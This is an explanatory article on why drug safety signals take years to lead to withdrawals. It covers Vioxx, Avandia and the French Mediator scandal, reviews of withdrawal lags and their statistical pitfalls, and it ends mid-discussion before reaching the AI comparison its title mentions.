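# The delay between safety signals and drug withdrawals: Vioxx, Avandia, Mediator and what they suggest for AI models

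## How drugs are monitored and taken off the market

Before a company can sell a new medicine, a regulator has to judge that its benefits outweigh its known harms. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in the European Union the European Medicines Agency (EMA) shares the task with national authorities. They rely on clinical trials, but some harms appear only once large numbers of ordinary patients take the drug. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, call such discoveries "part of the normal, natural history of approved drugs". By the FDA's count, 32% of the 222 new drugs it approved from 2001 to 2010 later received a prominent new warning, prompted a safety communication or left the market for safety reasons.

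Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of information on harms from drugs already on sale. Much of it consists of looking for safety signals, meaning information suggesting that a product may cause a previously unknown harm, or cause a known harm more often than previously thought. A signal is a reason to investigate but proves nothing by itself, because the patient's illness or another medicine may be the cause, as the EMA cautions in its guidance page *Signal management*. The lag is the time from a stated first signal to the drug's withdrawal or restriction.

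Vioxx, Avandia and Mediator are among the best-known cases of a long delay between safety signals and withdrawal. Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. Avandia (rosiglitazone), GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug, also went on sale in 1999. In 2010, after a long dispute over whether it caused heart attacks, European regulators suspended it, while the FDA kept it on sale under restrictions that it later lifted. Mediator (benfluorex), made by the French company Servier, went on sale in France in 1976 as a diabetes drug, though doctors often prescribed it for weight loss. It left the market in 2009 after evidence that it damaged heart valves.

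### Why trials before approval miss harms

Companies design their trials mainly to show that a drug works, which usually takes fewer patients than finding out whom it harms. In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) looked at 200 new medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010 and counted the people who had taken each one before approval. The median was 1,708 for ordinary medicines and 438 for medicines against rare diseases.

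Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 1,000. A group of 1,708 patients would be expected to include one or two cases, but nearly one time in five it would include none. According to figures in *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, ruling out a harm of that frequency with 95% to 99% confidence takes about 3,000 to 5,000 patients without a single case.

Even a large trial can miss harms that take a year or more to develop if the trial is short. The international guideline on drugs for long-term use recommends treating 300 patients for six months and only 100 for a year, and it includes no reasons for either number. Duijnhoven and colleagues examined 84 long-term medicines and found that about 80% met the guideline, but for 49 of the 84, fewer than 1,000 people had taken the drug for a year.

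Trials also have strict entry criteria that exclude many of the older and sicker patients who will later take the drug alongside several other medicines. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* lists this as one reason trials yield little information on drug interactions.

Bigger trials would help, up to a point. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled results from the Avandia trials. About 36 in every 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had a heart attack, and the estimated increase with Avandia was 43%. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a single trial would need about 30,000 patients on the drug and 30,000 off it to detect an increase of that size reliably. They think trials of that size would be difficult to run before approval, and requiring larger trials would also delay drugs that patients want sooner.

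### Why a rise in heart attacks is hard to notice

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients or companies describe suspected side effects. These reports have no comparison group. The FDA collects them in a national database, which it rebuilt in March 2026 as the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System. The method is weak because it depends on someone suspecting the drug and taking the trouble to report it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

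This matters less when the disease is rare and unusual. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* examines an unnamed drug and adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that affects at most 0.4 people in 100,000. Reviewers confirmed 11 cases. The reporting rate implies roughly 28,000 users, and a group that size would be expected to have about 0.1 cases. Even when the reviewers counted only the five firmest cases, the rate was 45 times the expected one.

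If the condition were heart attacks instead of Still's disease, 28,000 people would have about 100 heart attacks without the drug, at the rate in the Avandia comparison groups. A 43% increase would add about 43 more, scattered among many doctors. Each doctor would see an elderly or diabetic patient have the kind of heart attack such patients have anyway, with nothing in the individual case to indicate that the drug caused it.

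Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's international database and found 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking Vioxx. About 93% of those heart attacks happened before the drug was withdrawn, but the reports arrived only after the risk had become public. The search used three narrow diagnostic terms, so it may have missed earlier reports that doctors filed under a plainer heading. Still, the pattern suggests that publicity drove the reporting, whereas an early warning system needs reports to arrive before the risk is publicly known.

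Health records avoid this problem because a hospital records a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects a drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends health records over spontaneous reports for common events such as heart disease and cancer. Sentinel, the FDA's network of insurance claims and medical records, did not exist when Vioxx was on sale. It now covers more than 300 million people, according to the FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* (CDER is the agency's drug centre).

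### Relative risk and confidence intervals

Arguments about whether a drug causes a common event, such as a heart attack, depend on comparing rates. The relative risk is the rate of the event in people taking the drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. If 15 of 1,000 people taking a hypothetical drug have a heart attack, and 10 of 1,000 similar non-users do, the relative risk is 1.5. Some studies instead give an odds ratio, which here is 15/985 divided by 10/990, or 1.51. The two figures are nearly equal when the event is rare.

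Chance could explain some or all of that difference, since a gap of five heart attacks is not unusual with counts this small. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. A relative risk of 1 means no effect, so the data are compatible with both a harmless drug and one that triples the risk. With ten times as many people and the same rates (150 events against 100), the relative risk would still be 1.5, but the interval would narrow to about 1.2 to 1.9.

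Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes 1. A result that misses this mark is not evidence of safety. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records to check what the data would have shown at the end of each year that Vioxx was on sale. They compared heart attacks, strokes and heart failure in current users with those in past users. The ratio was 1.48 after two years, with an interval of 0.95 to 2.32, and 1.46 after three years, with an interval of 1.18 to 1.81. The estimate had hardly changed, but only the later one was significant.

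The confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the people who take a drug were sicker to begin with, the ratio will be misleading no matter how many patients the study includes. Statisticians call this confounding, and it is the usual objection to evidence from health records.

### The steps open to a regulator

A regulator that takes a signal seriously has a range of responses. In rough order of severity they are:

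1. Label change. The sponsor (the company that develops and sells the drug and holds its licence) adds the harm to the official prescribing information, as a side effect, a warning or a reason not to give the drug to certain patients.
2. Boxed warning. In the United States, a framed warning on the label tells doctors of a significant risk of serious harm.
3. Letter to doctors. The sponsor writes to prescribers directly, sometimes alongside a public announcement by the regulator.
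4. Required study. The sponsor has to gather more data while sale continues.
5. Restriction. Sale continues under limits on who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug.
6. Suspension. The regulator halts sale temporarily while it reviews the licence.
7. Withdrawal. Sale in a country ends, by the sponsor's choice or by the regulator's order.

Regulators can take these steps one after another or several at once (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*). Most cases go no further than the early steps. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) covers 603 potential signals that the FDA identified in its report database between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them: 319 led to a label change and 91 to no action. A regulator that withdrew every drug at the first signal would therefore remove many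 that should stay on the market, which is the main argument for taking time. But outsiders often cannot tell whether the agency judged well. In a sample of resolved signals examined more closely, 57 had relevant published research, which supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases.

On November 9, 2026, the FDA (2026) required a label change for GLP-1 drugs, a very widely used class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines, because they may increase the risk of a rare condition that damages the optic nerve. Patients can keep taking the drugs. Coffey (2026) reports in *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s* that the order covers 12 products, including Ozempic and Zepbound, and adds the risk to the "warnings and precautions" section of their labels.

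Required studies have a poor reputation. Duijnhoven and colleagues cite a US review which found that companies often made slow progress on them or none. The drug stays on sale while the question the study was meant to answer remains unresolved.

In the United States, the FDA imposes restrictions through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which Congress gave it the power to require in 2007. A REMS can also consist of milder measures, such as a leaflet for patients or a plan for informing doctors. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* gives the example of Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting antipsychotic injection that in fewer than 1% of cases causes delirium or heavy sedation, even coma, within about three hours. Only certified clinics may give it, and they must watch each patient for at least three hours. This works because the harm appears quickly and is easy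 to recognise. A heart attack after a year of tablets is much harder to catch this way, so limits on a drug like Avandia have to work mostly by reducing the number of people who take it.

Many withdrawals, including Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx, are formally voluntary. The FDA describes its own part as "requesting" a withdrawal, which it says it rarely does. A manufacturer that expects an order can withdraw the drug first, and then no authority has to rule on whether the drug caused the harm. The manufacturer can also give its own reasons. Onakpoya and colleagues note that when European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because of liver damage, the manufacturer said it had stopped selling the drug for commercial reasons.

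### The stages of the lag

The length of a delay depends on the starting point, so a critic and a defender of Merck could give different figures for Vioxx and both be correct. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Four years and three months earlier, in June 2000, the FDA had received the results of VIGOR, a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. A warning about heart attacks and strokes was added to the label in April 2002, two years and five months before the withdrawal. The results of the trial that finally led Merck to act came in the same month as the withdrawal.

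The delay can be divided into stages: harm occurs, someone notices, the data become available, analysts try to agree on what the data show, the regulator decides, and use stops. Different people control each stage. Doctors, patients and trial monitors are the ones who can notice harm, while access to the data depends on whoever holds them, often the sponsor. Patadia and colleagues estimate that health records can take six months to a year to reach researchers, even when no one is reluctant to share them.

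Most of the delay in withdrawing Vioxx came from disagreement over whether it caused harm. The FDA had the VIGOR trial results in 2000, but a common interpretation was that naproxen had protected the heart and Vioxx had not affected it. VIGOR compared Vioxx only with naproxen, so it could not settle the question. Researchers analyzing Avandia had far more trials to work with but disagreed for longer. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, there is no accepted standard for how much evidence of harm is enough. US law lets the FDA add a warning on "reasonable evidence of a causal association", but people disagree about what that means.

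Once the harm is agreed on, the regulator still has to weigh it against the drug's benefits and choose a step from the list. In reviews of past withdrawals, the whole process took years in a large share of cases. Use of a drug stops soon after a withdrawal, but it may continue after a milder step. In the European records that Patadia and colleagues studied, use of Vioxx peaked in the first three months of 2004, almost two years after the first warnings about heart attacks were added to its label.

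## Reviews of how long withdrawals took

Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson, three researchers at Oxford, have measured the lag across many drugs at once. For their 2015 review, Onakpoya and colleagues searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks, and found 407 medicines that had left the market in at least one country. They kept the 95 for which the records gave deaths as a reason. For each drug they looked up the launch, the first reported death and the first withdrawal in any country, which gave them three intervals:

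- from launch to the first reported death
- from launch to the first withdrawal
- from the first reported death to the first withdrawal

Only the last interval is a lag between a signal and a withdrawal. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 (38%) were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 12 (15%) during the second year and 38 (47%) later. The first two intervals were shorter for more recent drugs, but the lag did not consistently shorten over six decades. According to the review, faster action could have prevented some deaths. Many patients waited longer than these figures suggest, because the lag is measured to the first withdrawal in any country and at least 16 of the 95 drugs stayed on sale elsewhere.

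The lag averaged 4 years when patients died at normal doses and 13 years when they died of overdoses. One would expect a longer lag after overdoses, since an overdose death is weak evidence of danger to patients who take the drug as directed. The longest lag was 56 years, for the sedative phenobarbital. A doctor described a fatal poisoning in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. A few cases like this can raise an average considerably. Just over half of the 81 drugs had a lag of two years or less, so the typical lag was shorter than the averages.

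In 79 of the 95 cases (83%), the evidence for withdrawal came from case reports, which describe individual patients whom a drug appeared to have harmed. Randomised trials contributed evidence in only eight. Vioxx and Avandia are unusual because the arguments over them depended on trials and pooled analyses. The most common reason for withdrawal in the review was liver damage, which is easier for doctors to trace to a drug than a heart attack is.

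In 2016 the same team published a larger review of 462 products withdrawn because of any adverse reaction, fatal or not. This time they measured the delay between the first published report of that reaction and the withdrawal. The median was 6 years for all the products and 3 years for those launched after 1960. Case reports were again the most common evidence, but their share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% (9 of 26) for those launched from 2000 to 2008.

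### Whether the withdrawals were justified

In *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths* (2017), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson examined whether withdrawal had been the right step for 83 drugs, leaving out deaths from overdose. They used an algorithm based on four questions: whether doctors can identify the patients at special risk, whether monitoring can catch the harm in time, whether anything can prevent the harm, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms for the patients the drug is meant for. Depending on the answers, the recommendation is to inform patients, add a caution, rule out the drug's use in certain patients or revoke its licence.

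The authors judged 80 of the 83 withdrawals (96%) justified. The algorithm gave revocation as the only acceptable option in 62 cases and as one of two in 17. One of the three exceptions was the antipsychotic clozapine, which can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Blood tests can detect the loss, and the authors thought the benefits outweighed the harms, so the algorithm recommended a caution.

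The 96% offers limited reassurance because the algorithm assumes that the drug caused the harm. For example, it rates the withdrawal of Avandia as justified, but the dispute was over whether Avandia caused heart attacks. Studies that tested the suspected link are better evidence. Onakpoya and colleagues found such studies for 57 of the 83 drugs, and 52 of these drugs had evidence of an association. But regulators and sponsors seldom had such studies when they acted, since one appeared before the year of withdrawal for only 12 drugs. They also often acted on very few deaths, with a median of nine reported before withdrawal.

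### Drugs that the reviews leave out

All three Oxford studies cover only drugs that were withdrawn, so they omit harmful drugs that are still on sale, including those with the longest delays. A review completed in 2008 would have left out Mediator, which had by then been sold in France for 32 years. The average delay among withdrawn drugs is therefore likely to understate the average among all drugs that should be withdrawn.

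The reviews also leave out false alarms and the many signals that led only to a milder step than withdrawal. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* (2023), only about 5% to 7% of drugs with a safety alert are later withdrawn.

Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that a regulator could suspend a drug temporarily after a report of a death while it gathers more information. They also propose a lower threshold for deaths in trials, using a 90% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%, which would flag more drugs for investigation. Both rules might well save lives, but a sample of withdrawn drugs cannot show how many useful medicines they would interrupt, or therefore whether they would do more good than harm.

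Wrongly removing a drug can have lasting effects. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, describe doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in the United States in 1983 amid lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Research later disproved the link, but the drug did not return until 2013. Of the 166 drugs in their review that were removed from the US market between 1955 and 2026, doxylamine and three others came back. They do not measure the time from signal to removal, and their classification is not always reliable. For example, they list Vioxx among the drugs banned by the FDA, although Merck withdrew it.

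A better design follows every drug approved in a given period. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, followed the 528 new drugs that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2%) had been withdrawn. In the United States, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, the agency had taken at least one safety action on 36 of them, but only two had left the market for safety reasons. The first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval. Studies like these show how rare withdrawal is, but researchers would have to follow every signal in the same way to show how often signals are false alarms.

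### Why recent lags can look too short

A review can include only withdrawals that happened before its cutoff date, so a recently launched drug can be in the sample only if it was withdrawn quickly. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it can make delays appear to have shortened when they have not.

Suppose that four harmful drugs are launched in each of four years, and that the first signal for each drug comes in its launch year. In every group, one drug is withdrawn after 2 years, one after 6, one after 10 and one after 14. The true average lag is always 8 years. A review that ends in 2013 would find this:

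| Launch year | Lags in the review (years) | Lags missing from the review (years) | Average lag in the review (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | none | 8 |
| 2000 | 2, 6, 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 2005 | 2, 6 | 10, 14 | 4 |
| 2010 | 2 | 6, 10, 14 | 2 |

The average time to withdrawal appears to fall by three-quarters, although regulators have not become faster. One way to correct for this is to follow every group for the same length of time and count all the harmful drugs, including those still on sale. In this example, one drug in four is withdrawn within three years, whatever the launch year. This method is hard to apply to real drugs because nobody has a complete list of the harmful ones.

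The error can be large. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, studied the same problem in data on how long side effects take to appear. In one of their simulations, the true average was 20 units of time, and half of all reactions occurred within the longest period the database could cover. Ignoring truncation gave an average of about 4. A method that allowed for truncation came close to 20 with 500 cases, but it has to assume a general shape for the distribution because the data include no delays longer than the period covered.

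Truncation bears on a disagreement about the 2016 review. Its authors saw no consistent reduction in the lag among drugs launched after 1960. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, regrouped their data by launch date and saw a dramatic improvement. He also argued that drugs launched before 1961 have little relevance today, since most countries set up their monitoring systems only after the thalidomide disaster, which came to light that year. These are his figures, with the range covering the middle half of the drugs in brackets:

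| Launch period | Drugs | Median years from launch to withdrawal | Median years from first report to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 37 (27–57) | 16 (6–28) |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 17 (10–22) | 5 (1–11) |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 6 (4–12) | 2 (0–6) |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 3 (1–6) | 1 (0–2) |

Rawson does not correct for truncation, so the last row is the least reliable. A drug launched in 2008 could appear there only if it was withdrawn within about five years.

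Truncation cannot explain the whole decline, however. The review covers at least 23 years after launch for every drug in the two middle rows, so withdrawals within 23 years can be compared fairly. About three-quarters or more of the 1961–1975 drugs were withdrawn within that time. Only about a quarter of the whole group were withdrawn in under 10 years, so the median for those withdrawn within 23 years must be at least 10 years. For the 1976–1990 drugs, it is at most 6. The time from launch to withdrawal therefore did shorten among drugs withdrawn within 23 years. Whether the lag itself shortened is harder to say, because the table gives the two intervals separately and does not show how they combine for each drug.

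The 2015 review found no consistent decline in lags, even though truncation should have made recent ones look shorter. This makes it less likely that the review missed a large improvement, though with 81 drugs and a wide scatter it could have missed a modest one. Its finding that deaths are now reported sooner after launch is more doubtful, because the sample could not include recent drugs whose first reported death came late, such as a drug launched in 2005 with a first reported death in 2015.

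### How the starting date changes the lag

In Lexchin's Canadian data, the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn 1,267 days after approval and the blood-pressure drug sitaxsentan after 1,275 days. The lag from the first serious safety warning to withdrawal was 23 days for cerivastatin but 1,255 days for sitaxsentan, whose warning came less than three weeks after approval. Half of the 22 withdrawn drugs never had a serious warning, so this lag can't be calculated for them.

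An official warning is a convenient starting date because it is public and precise, but the regulator chooses when to issue it. If an agency ignores a problem for three years, then issues a warning and withdraws the drug a month later, the measured delay is one month.

Starting from the first report avoids this but can be unfair to the regulator, because researchers pick out that report years later, when they already know the outcome. At the time it was one of many, and most are never followed up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked at 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had found in databases of spontaneous reports, and found no later study that confirmed any of them. In earlier work on 63 published case reports, Loke and colleagues found that 52 had received no detailed evaluation almost six years later, and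 that controlled studies had supported only three. Most of these suspicions were untested, not disproved, but a regulator could hardly have withdrawn a drug over each one.

The first published report can also be too late to be a fair starting date if the sponsor knew of the harm earlier. Onakpoya and colleagues give the example of dithiazanine iodide, which was withdrawn after eight deaths. Medical journals had described only two of the deaths, and the other six appeared in a company brochure.

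## Case reports: Mediator in France, 1976 to 2009

Case reports provided the evidence for most of the withdrawals in the Oxford reviews, and they should have been well suited to detecting Mediator's harms. The drug caused pulmonary arterial hypertension, which is rare high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs that can be fatal. It also damaged heart valves, which lets blood leak backwards and in bad cases requires surgery. A doctor who finds either condition without one of its usual causes has a reason to ask about drugs, which is much less true of a heart attack. Two closely related drugs had also already caused both harms. Yet Mediator stayed on sale in France for more than ten years after the authorities received a report of valve damage in February 1999, and an estimated 500 to 2,000 people died from it over its whole time on the market.

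The fullest account of the delay is *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®* (2011), by Bensadon, Marie and Morelle of the French social affairs inspectorate (IGAS). In the six weeks they had, they interviewed about 100 people and went through files covering 40 years. They already knew the outcome when they wrote, and they warned readers against generalising from one drug.

### Three drugs with the same active substance

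In the 1960s Servier was looking for appetite suppressants that would work like amphetamine without its stimulant effects. It tested more than 280 molecules, concentrating on relatives of norfenfluramine, a modified amphetamine that two American researchers had described in 1960 and 1961. Fenfluramine went on sale in 1963 as Pondéral. Dexfenfluramine, a purified form of it, followed as Isoméride. Doctors call these two drugs the fenfluramines. Benfluorex, the active ingredient in Mediator, came from the same research.

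Dexfenfluramine, fenfluramine and benfluorex all turn into norfenfluramine in the body. Benfluorex breaks down too quickly for tests to detect it in the blood, so almost any effect it has must come from what it turns into. At the recommended daily doses of 30 mg of dexfenfluramine, 60 mg of fenfluramine and 450 mg of benfluorex, each drug produced about 50 nanograms of norfenfluramine per millilitre of blood. Someone taking Mediator (benfluorex) for diabetes therefore got about as much norfenfluramine as someone taking Isoméride (dexfenfluramine) to lose weight.

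Norfenfluramine activates a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2B. Derumeaux, Ernande and colleagues (2012) write in *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* that this makes connective-tissue cells multiply, which explains how the drug can scar a valve.

In 1970 Servier's researchers published two papers on benfluorex in the same volume. In one they described it as "clearly a potent anorexic", meaning an appetite suppressant. In the other they suggested that it might act on fats and sugars in the body, but added that the data did not allow a precise hypothesis. Servier marketed the drug for its possible action on fats and sugars rather than as an appetite suppressant. In 1974 the French health ministry licensed it as Mediator, for use alongside dieting by people with high levels of fat in the blood and overweight people with diabetes.

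Mediator's generic name, benfluorex, was awkward for Servier because the World Health Organization uses the ending "-orex" for appetite suppressants. Servier asked the French authorities to get the name changed, arguing that the drug's effect on appetite was very weak and incidental. The name stayed, but most people forgot what the ending meant.

### How Mediator escaped the 1995 restrictions

By the end of 1994, French pharmacovigilance staff had counted 47 cases of pulmonary arterial hypertension in users of one fenfluramine and 16 in users of the other. Servier had launched a large international study, and in March 1995 the results linked the disease to appetite suppressants, particularly the fenfluramines.

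Restrictions followed quickly. In May 1995 the national pharmacovigilance committee, which advises the French medicines agency, extended its existing limits on the fenfluramines to "all appetite suppressants". Doctors were to prescribe them only to obese patients for whom dieting had failed, and for no more than three months. The agency tightened the rules on the fenfluramines again in October and suspended both drugs in September 1997.

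None of this applied to Mediator, because the agency took "all appetite suppressants" to mean drugs licensed for that use, and Mediator was licensed for metabolic disorders. The health ministry, however, used a list based on pharmacology. In 1995 it banned pharmacists from making up their own preparations with any of 42 appetite suppressants, including benfluorex. Pharmacists could therefore not make benfluorex capsules themselves but could still dispense Mediator, which contained the same drug. Bensadon and colleagues found that nobody in the agency's evaluation department had noticed the contradiction.

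The classification probably also kept the number of case reports down. After 1997, doctors knew to suspect Isoméride when a patient who had taken it had a leaking heart valve, but they had little reason to suspect a diabetes tablet. Mediator's product information mentioned neither valve damage nor pulmonary hypertension until 2009, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin.

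### Two reports in 1999

On 18 May 1995 the pharmacovigilance system opened an informal inquiry into benfluorex because of its chemical relationship to the fenfluramines, and it made the inquiry official three years later. A technical committee, which does the preparatory work, discussed the drug at 17 meetings between 1995 and 2005, but the question never appeared on the national committee's agenda during that time.

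Two reports in 1999 might have changed this. On 10 February a doctor reported a case of aortic valve disease to the regional centre in Marseille, which entered it in the national database six days later. A case of pulmonary arterial hypertension followed in June. That month the agency's pharmacovigilance unit wrote to the head of drug evaluation, connecting the two cases with the fenfluramines and asking for a faster review. The inspectors found no reply.

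The national committee heard about Mediator in July 1999, but only under "any other business", and the papers for the meeting left out the valve case. The papers for the licensing committee, which met a day later, included it. By then the pharmacovigilance unit had reclassified the drug's role in the case as "doubtful", without consulting the technical committee or asking Marseille for the detailed records that the reporting doctor had supplied.

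Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn Mediator in 1999, and that the lung case alone would have justified it. A case report is stronger evidence when there is already a good reason to expect the harm, and the agency knew that Mediator released the same substance as two drugs it had suspended for these risks. Without that knowledge, one or two reports would seem weak grounds for withdrawal, because researchers confirm few such suspicions.

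Patients also had little to lose if Mediator was withdrawn. Reviewers had rejected the diabetes use in 1987 and again in 1995, noting that the trials lacked controls and that only a small share of patients had benefited. The agency did not carry out either decision. It removed diabetes from the licence in April 1997, but wrote to Servier in June to restore it, a reversal the inspectors could not explain. Servier then produced a new study and asked the agency to recognise Mediator as a main treatment for diabetes. The agency refused in 2000, but a year later confirmed the original use as an addition to dieting.

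Still, a reasonable official at the time might have thought two cases were too few to justify withdrawal. Telling doctors nothing is harder to defend, since a warning would have done patients very little harm and, if the suspicion was right, would have led doctors to report more cases.

### Ten years of requests for more evidence

After 1999 the French authorities repeatedly received new information about Mediator, and they usually responded by asking for more.

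| Date | New information or proposal | What followed in France |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 onwards | At Italy's request, European regulators began discussing benfluorex, and Italian reports described the toxicity of norfenfluramine | The discussions dragged on without a decision |
| February 2001 | Servier proposed a 12-month trial with heart scans | The inspectors found no sign that the trial took place |
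| October 2003 | Spain told the European agency of a valve case, and Servier gave up the drug's licence there and in Italy | Neither French pharmacovigilance committee heard of it in those terms |
| November 2005 | Warning signs had accumulated | The national committee asked for label changes and further studies |
| March 2007 | The national committee reviewed the whole file and asked for a new assessment of benefits and risks | In July the agency removed the blood-fat use and kept the diabetes use |
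| July 2009 | Studies of valve damage were under way or planned | The national committee decided to wait for all of them, although one would take at least another year |

The trial that Servier proposed in 2001 might have answered the question by about 2003, since it would have lasted only a year and included the right measurement. Meanwhile, about 300,000 people in France were taking the drug each year, according to insurance figures cited in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010).

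Communication inside the agency was poor. In April 2006 its director signed a letter telling France's national auditors that Mediator had left the market, but the drug stayed on sale for more than three more years. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that none of the agency's successive directors had received accurate information about the drug.

The 2007 decision shows that a label change can have little effect. The agency removed high blood fats from the drug's approved uses but did not write to doctors about it, and they went on prescribing as before. Off-label use rose from about 20% of prescriptions to about 70%, though much of that rise was probably due to prescriptions for high blood fats being newly counted as off-label.

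Use might also have fallen if the public insurance system had stopped paying for Mediator. In 1999 the committee that advises ministers on reimbursement rated the drug's medical value as insufficient, a rating it gave to 835 of 4,490 products. Ministers cut the price by 23.5% over the next few years but left the reimbursement rate at 65%. They spread removals from reimbursement over three rounds and put Mediator in the last. When that round came in 2006, the committee postponed its opinion on the drug's use in diabetes because the agency was reassessing that use, and the agency was still examining another study from Servier.

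The inspectors put most of the blame on Servier, which had lobbied every institution involved for 35 years. In 1999, for example, it removed from a document for the agency a sentence acknowledging that benfluorex was only a precursor, with no activity of its own. But the inspectors also described an overworked agency that made 80,000 decisions a year and feared being sued by companies. Its committees sought scientific consensus before acting, so each new study became a reason for delay. At least two of its most senior officials formed financial ties with Servier after leaving their posts. In the inspectors' view, officials had applied the precautionary principle backwards, giving the benefit of the doubt to the drug instead of the patient.

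### The studies that ended sales

The inspectors credit Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at Brest University Hospital, and other outsiders with raising the alarm. In 2009 she and her colleagues described six patients who had taken Mediator, five with pulmonary arterial hypertension and one with severe valve disease. Other doctors had published two cases of valve disease, one in Spain in 2003 and one in France in 2006. The six new cases strengthened the suspicion, but there was still no comparison group.

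Frachon's group therefore carried out a case-control study, which starts from people who have a disease and looks back at what they took. They searched the hospital's records from January 2003 to June 2009 and found 682 patients with a leaking mitral valve. Of these, 636 had a recorded cause, such as an earlier infection or a torn valve, and 19 had files with too little information. The remaining 27, who had no known cause, were the cases. For each case, the researchers chose two controls of the same sex and similar age whose leak had a known cause. Nurses who did not know which group a patient belonged to then telephoned patients and family doctors to ask about drugs.

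Nineteen of the 27 cases (70%) had taken Mediator, compared with three of the 54 controls (6%). All three controls had started it after their diagnosis. The odds ratio was 40.4 (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 168.3).

That estimate needs some correction because the cases were heavier than the controls and more often had diabetes, as people taking Mediator would be expected to even if the drug were harmless. Some had also taken dexfenfluramine. Adjusting for these differences lowered the odds ratio to 17.1, with an interval of 3.5 to 83. The study was too small to give a precise figure, and it relied partly on memory, although family doctors checked their files. But even the bottom of the interval is far above the disputed increase for Avandia. Because the effect was so large and the form of disease was unusual, 81 patients in one hospital were enough for a clear result.

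In a far larger study, Alain Weill and colleagues at the national health insurance fund compared hospital admissions for valve disease in 43,044 people with diabetes who had taken Mediator and 1,005,129 who had not. On 27 October 2009 the fund sent the agency preliminary results, with a letter stating that the very high relative risks strongly suggested a severe side effect.

Critics objected in a published *Letter to the Editor* that the insurance database did not record smoking or body weight and covered only the most serious other illnesses. All Mediator users were also taking at least one other diabetes drug, so they may have been sicker to begin with. These are fair objections to the exact size of the estimate, but they matter less because this was not the only study.

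The third study avoided the problem by randomly assigning patients to treatment. Servier had set up the trial, REGULATE, to compare Mediator with another diabetes drug, pioglitazone. Derumeaux and colleagues report that 846 patients in eight countries took one drug or the other for about a year. Each had a heart ultrasound at the start and end, and two experts read the scans without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

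Usable pairs of scans were available for 615 patients. A new or worse valve leak appeared in 82 of 310 patients on Mediator (27%) and 33 of 305 on pioglitazone (11%), an odds ratio of 2.97 (confidence interval 1.91 to 4.63). In the aortic valve alone, this happened in 42 patients on Mediator and three on pioglitazone. Almost all the new leaks were minor, and none was moderate or severe. Mediator also lowered blood sugar less than pioglitazone did. More than a quarter of the patients had no usable pair of scans, which weakens the evidence. But Servier collected and analysed the data itself, so any bias in its own favour would have tended to hide the harm.

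The scans also help explain why doctors reported so few cases. When the trial began, 84% of the patients already had at least one valve that did not work perfectly, usually because of a trivial leak. A minor leak after a year on Mediator would therefore have looked ordinary even to a doctor who ordered a scan. The Brest cases were much more severe, and about half of those patients had needed valve surgery. Case reports could reveal only severe damage and could not show how common the milder form was.

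The case reports did, however, lead to the studies that measured the risk. REGULATE's organisers added heart scans to the trial after a published case report linked benfluorex to valve disease. They designed the trial in 2005, recruited patients from March 2006 and finished follow-up in January 2009.

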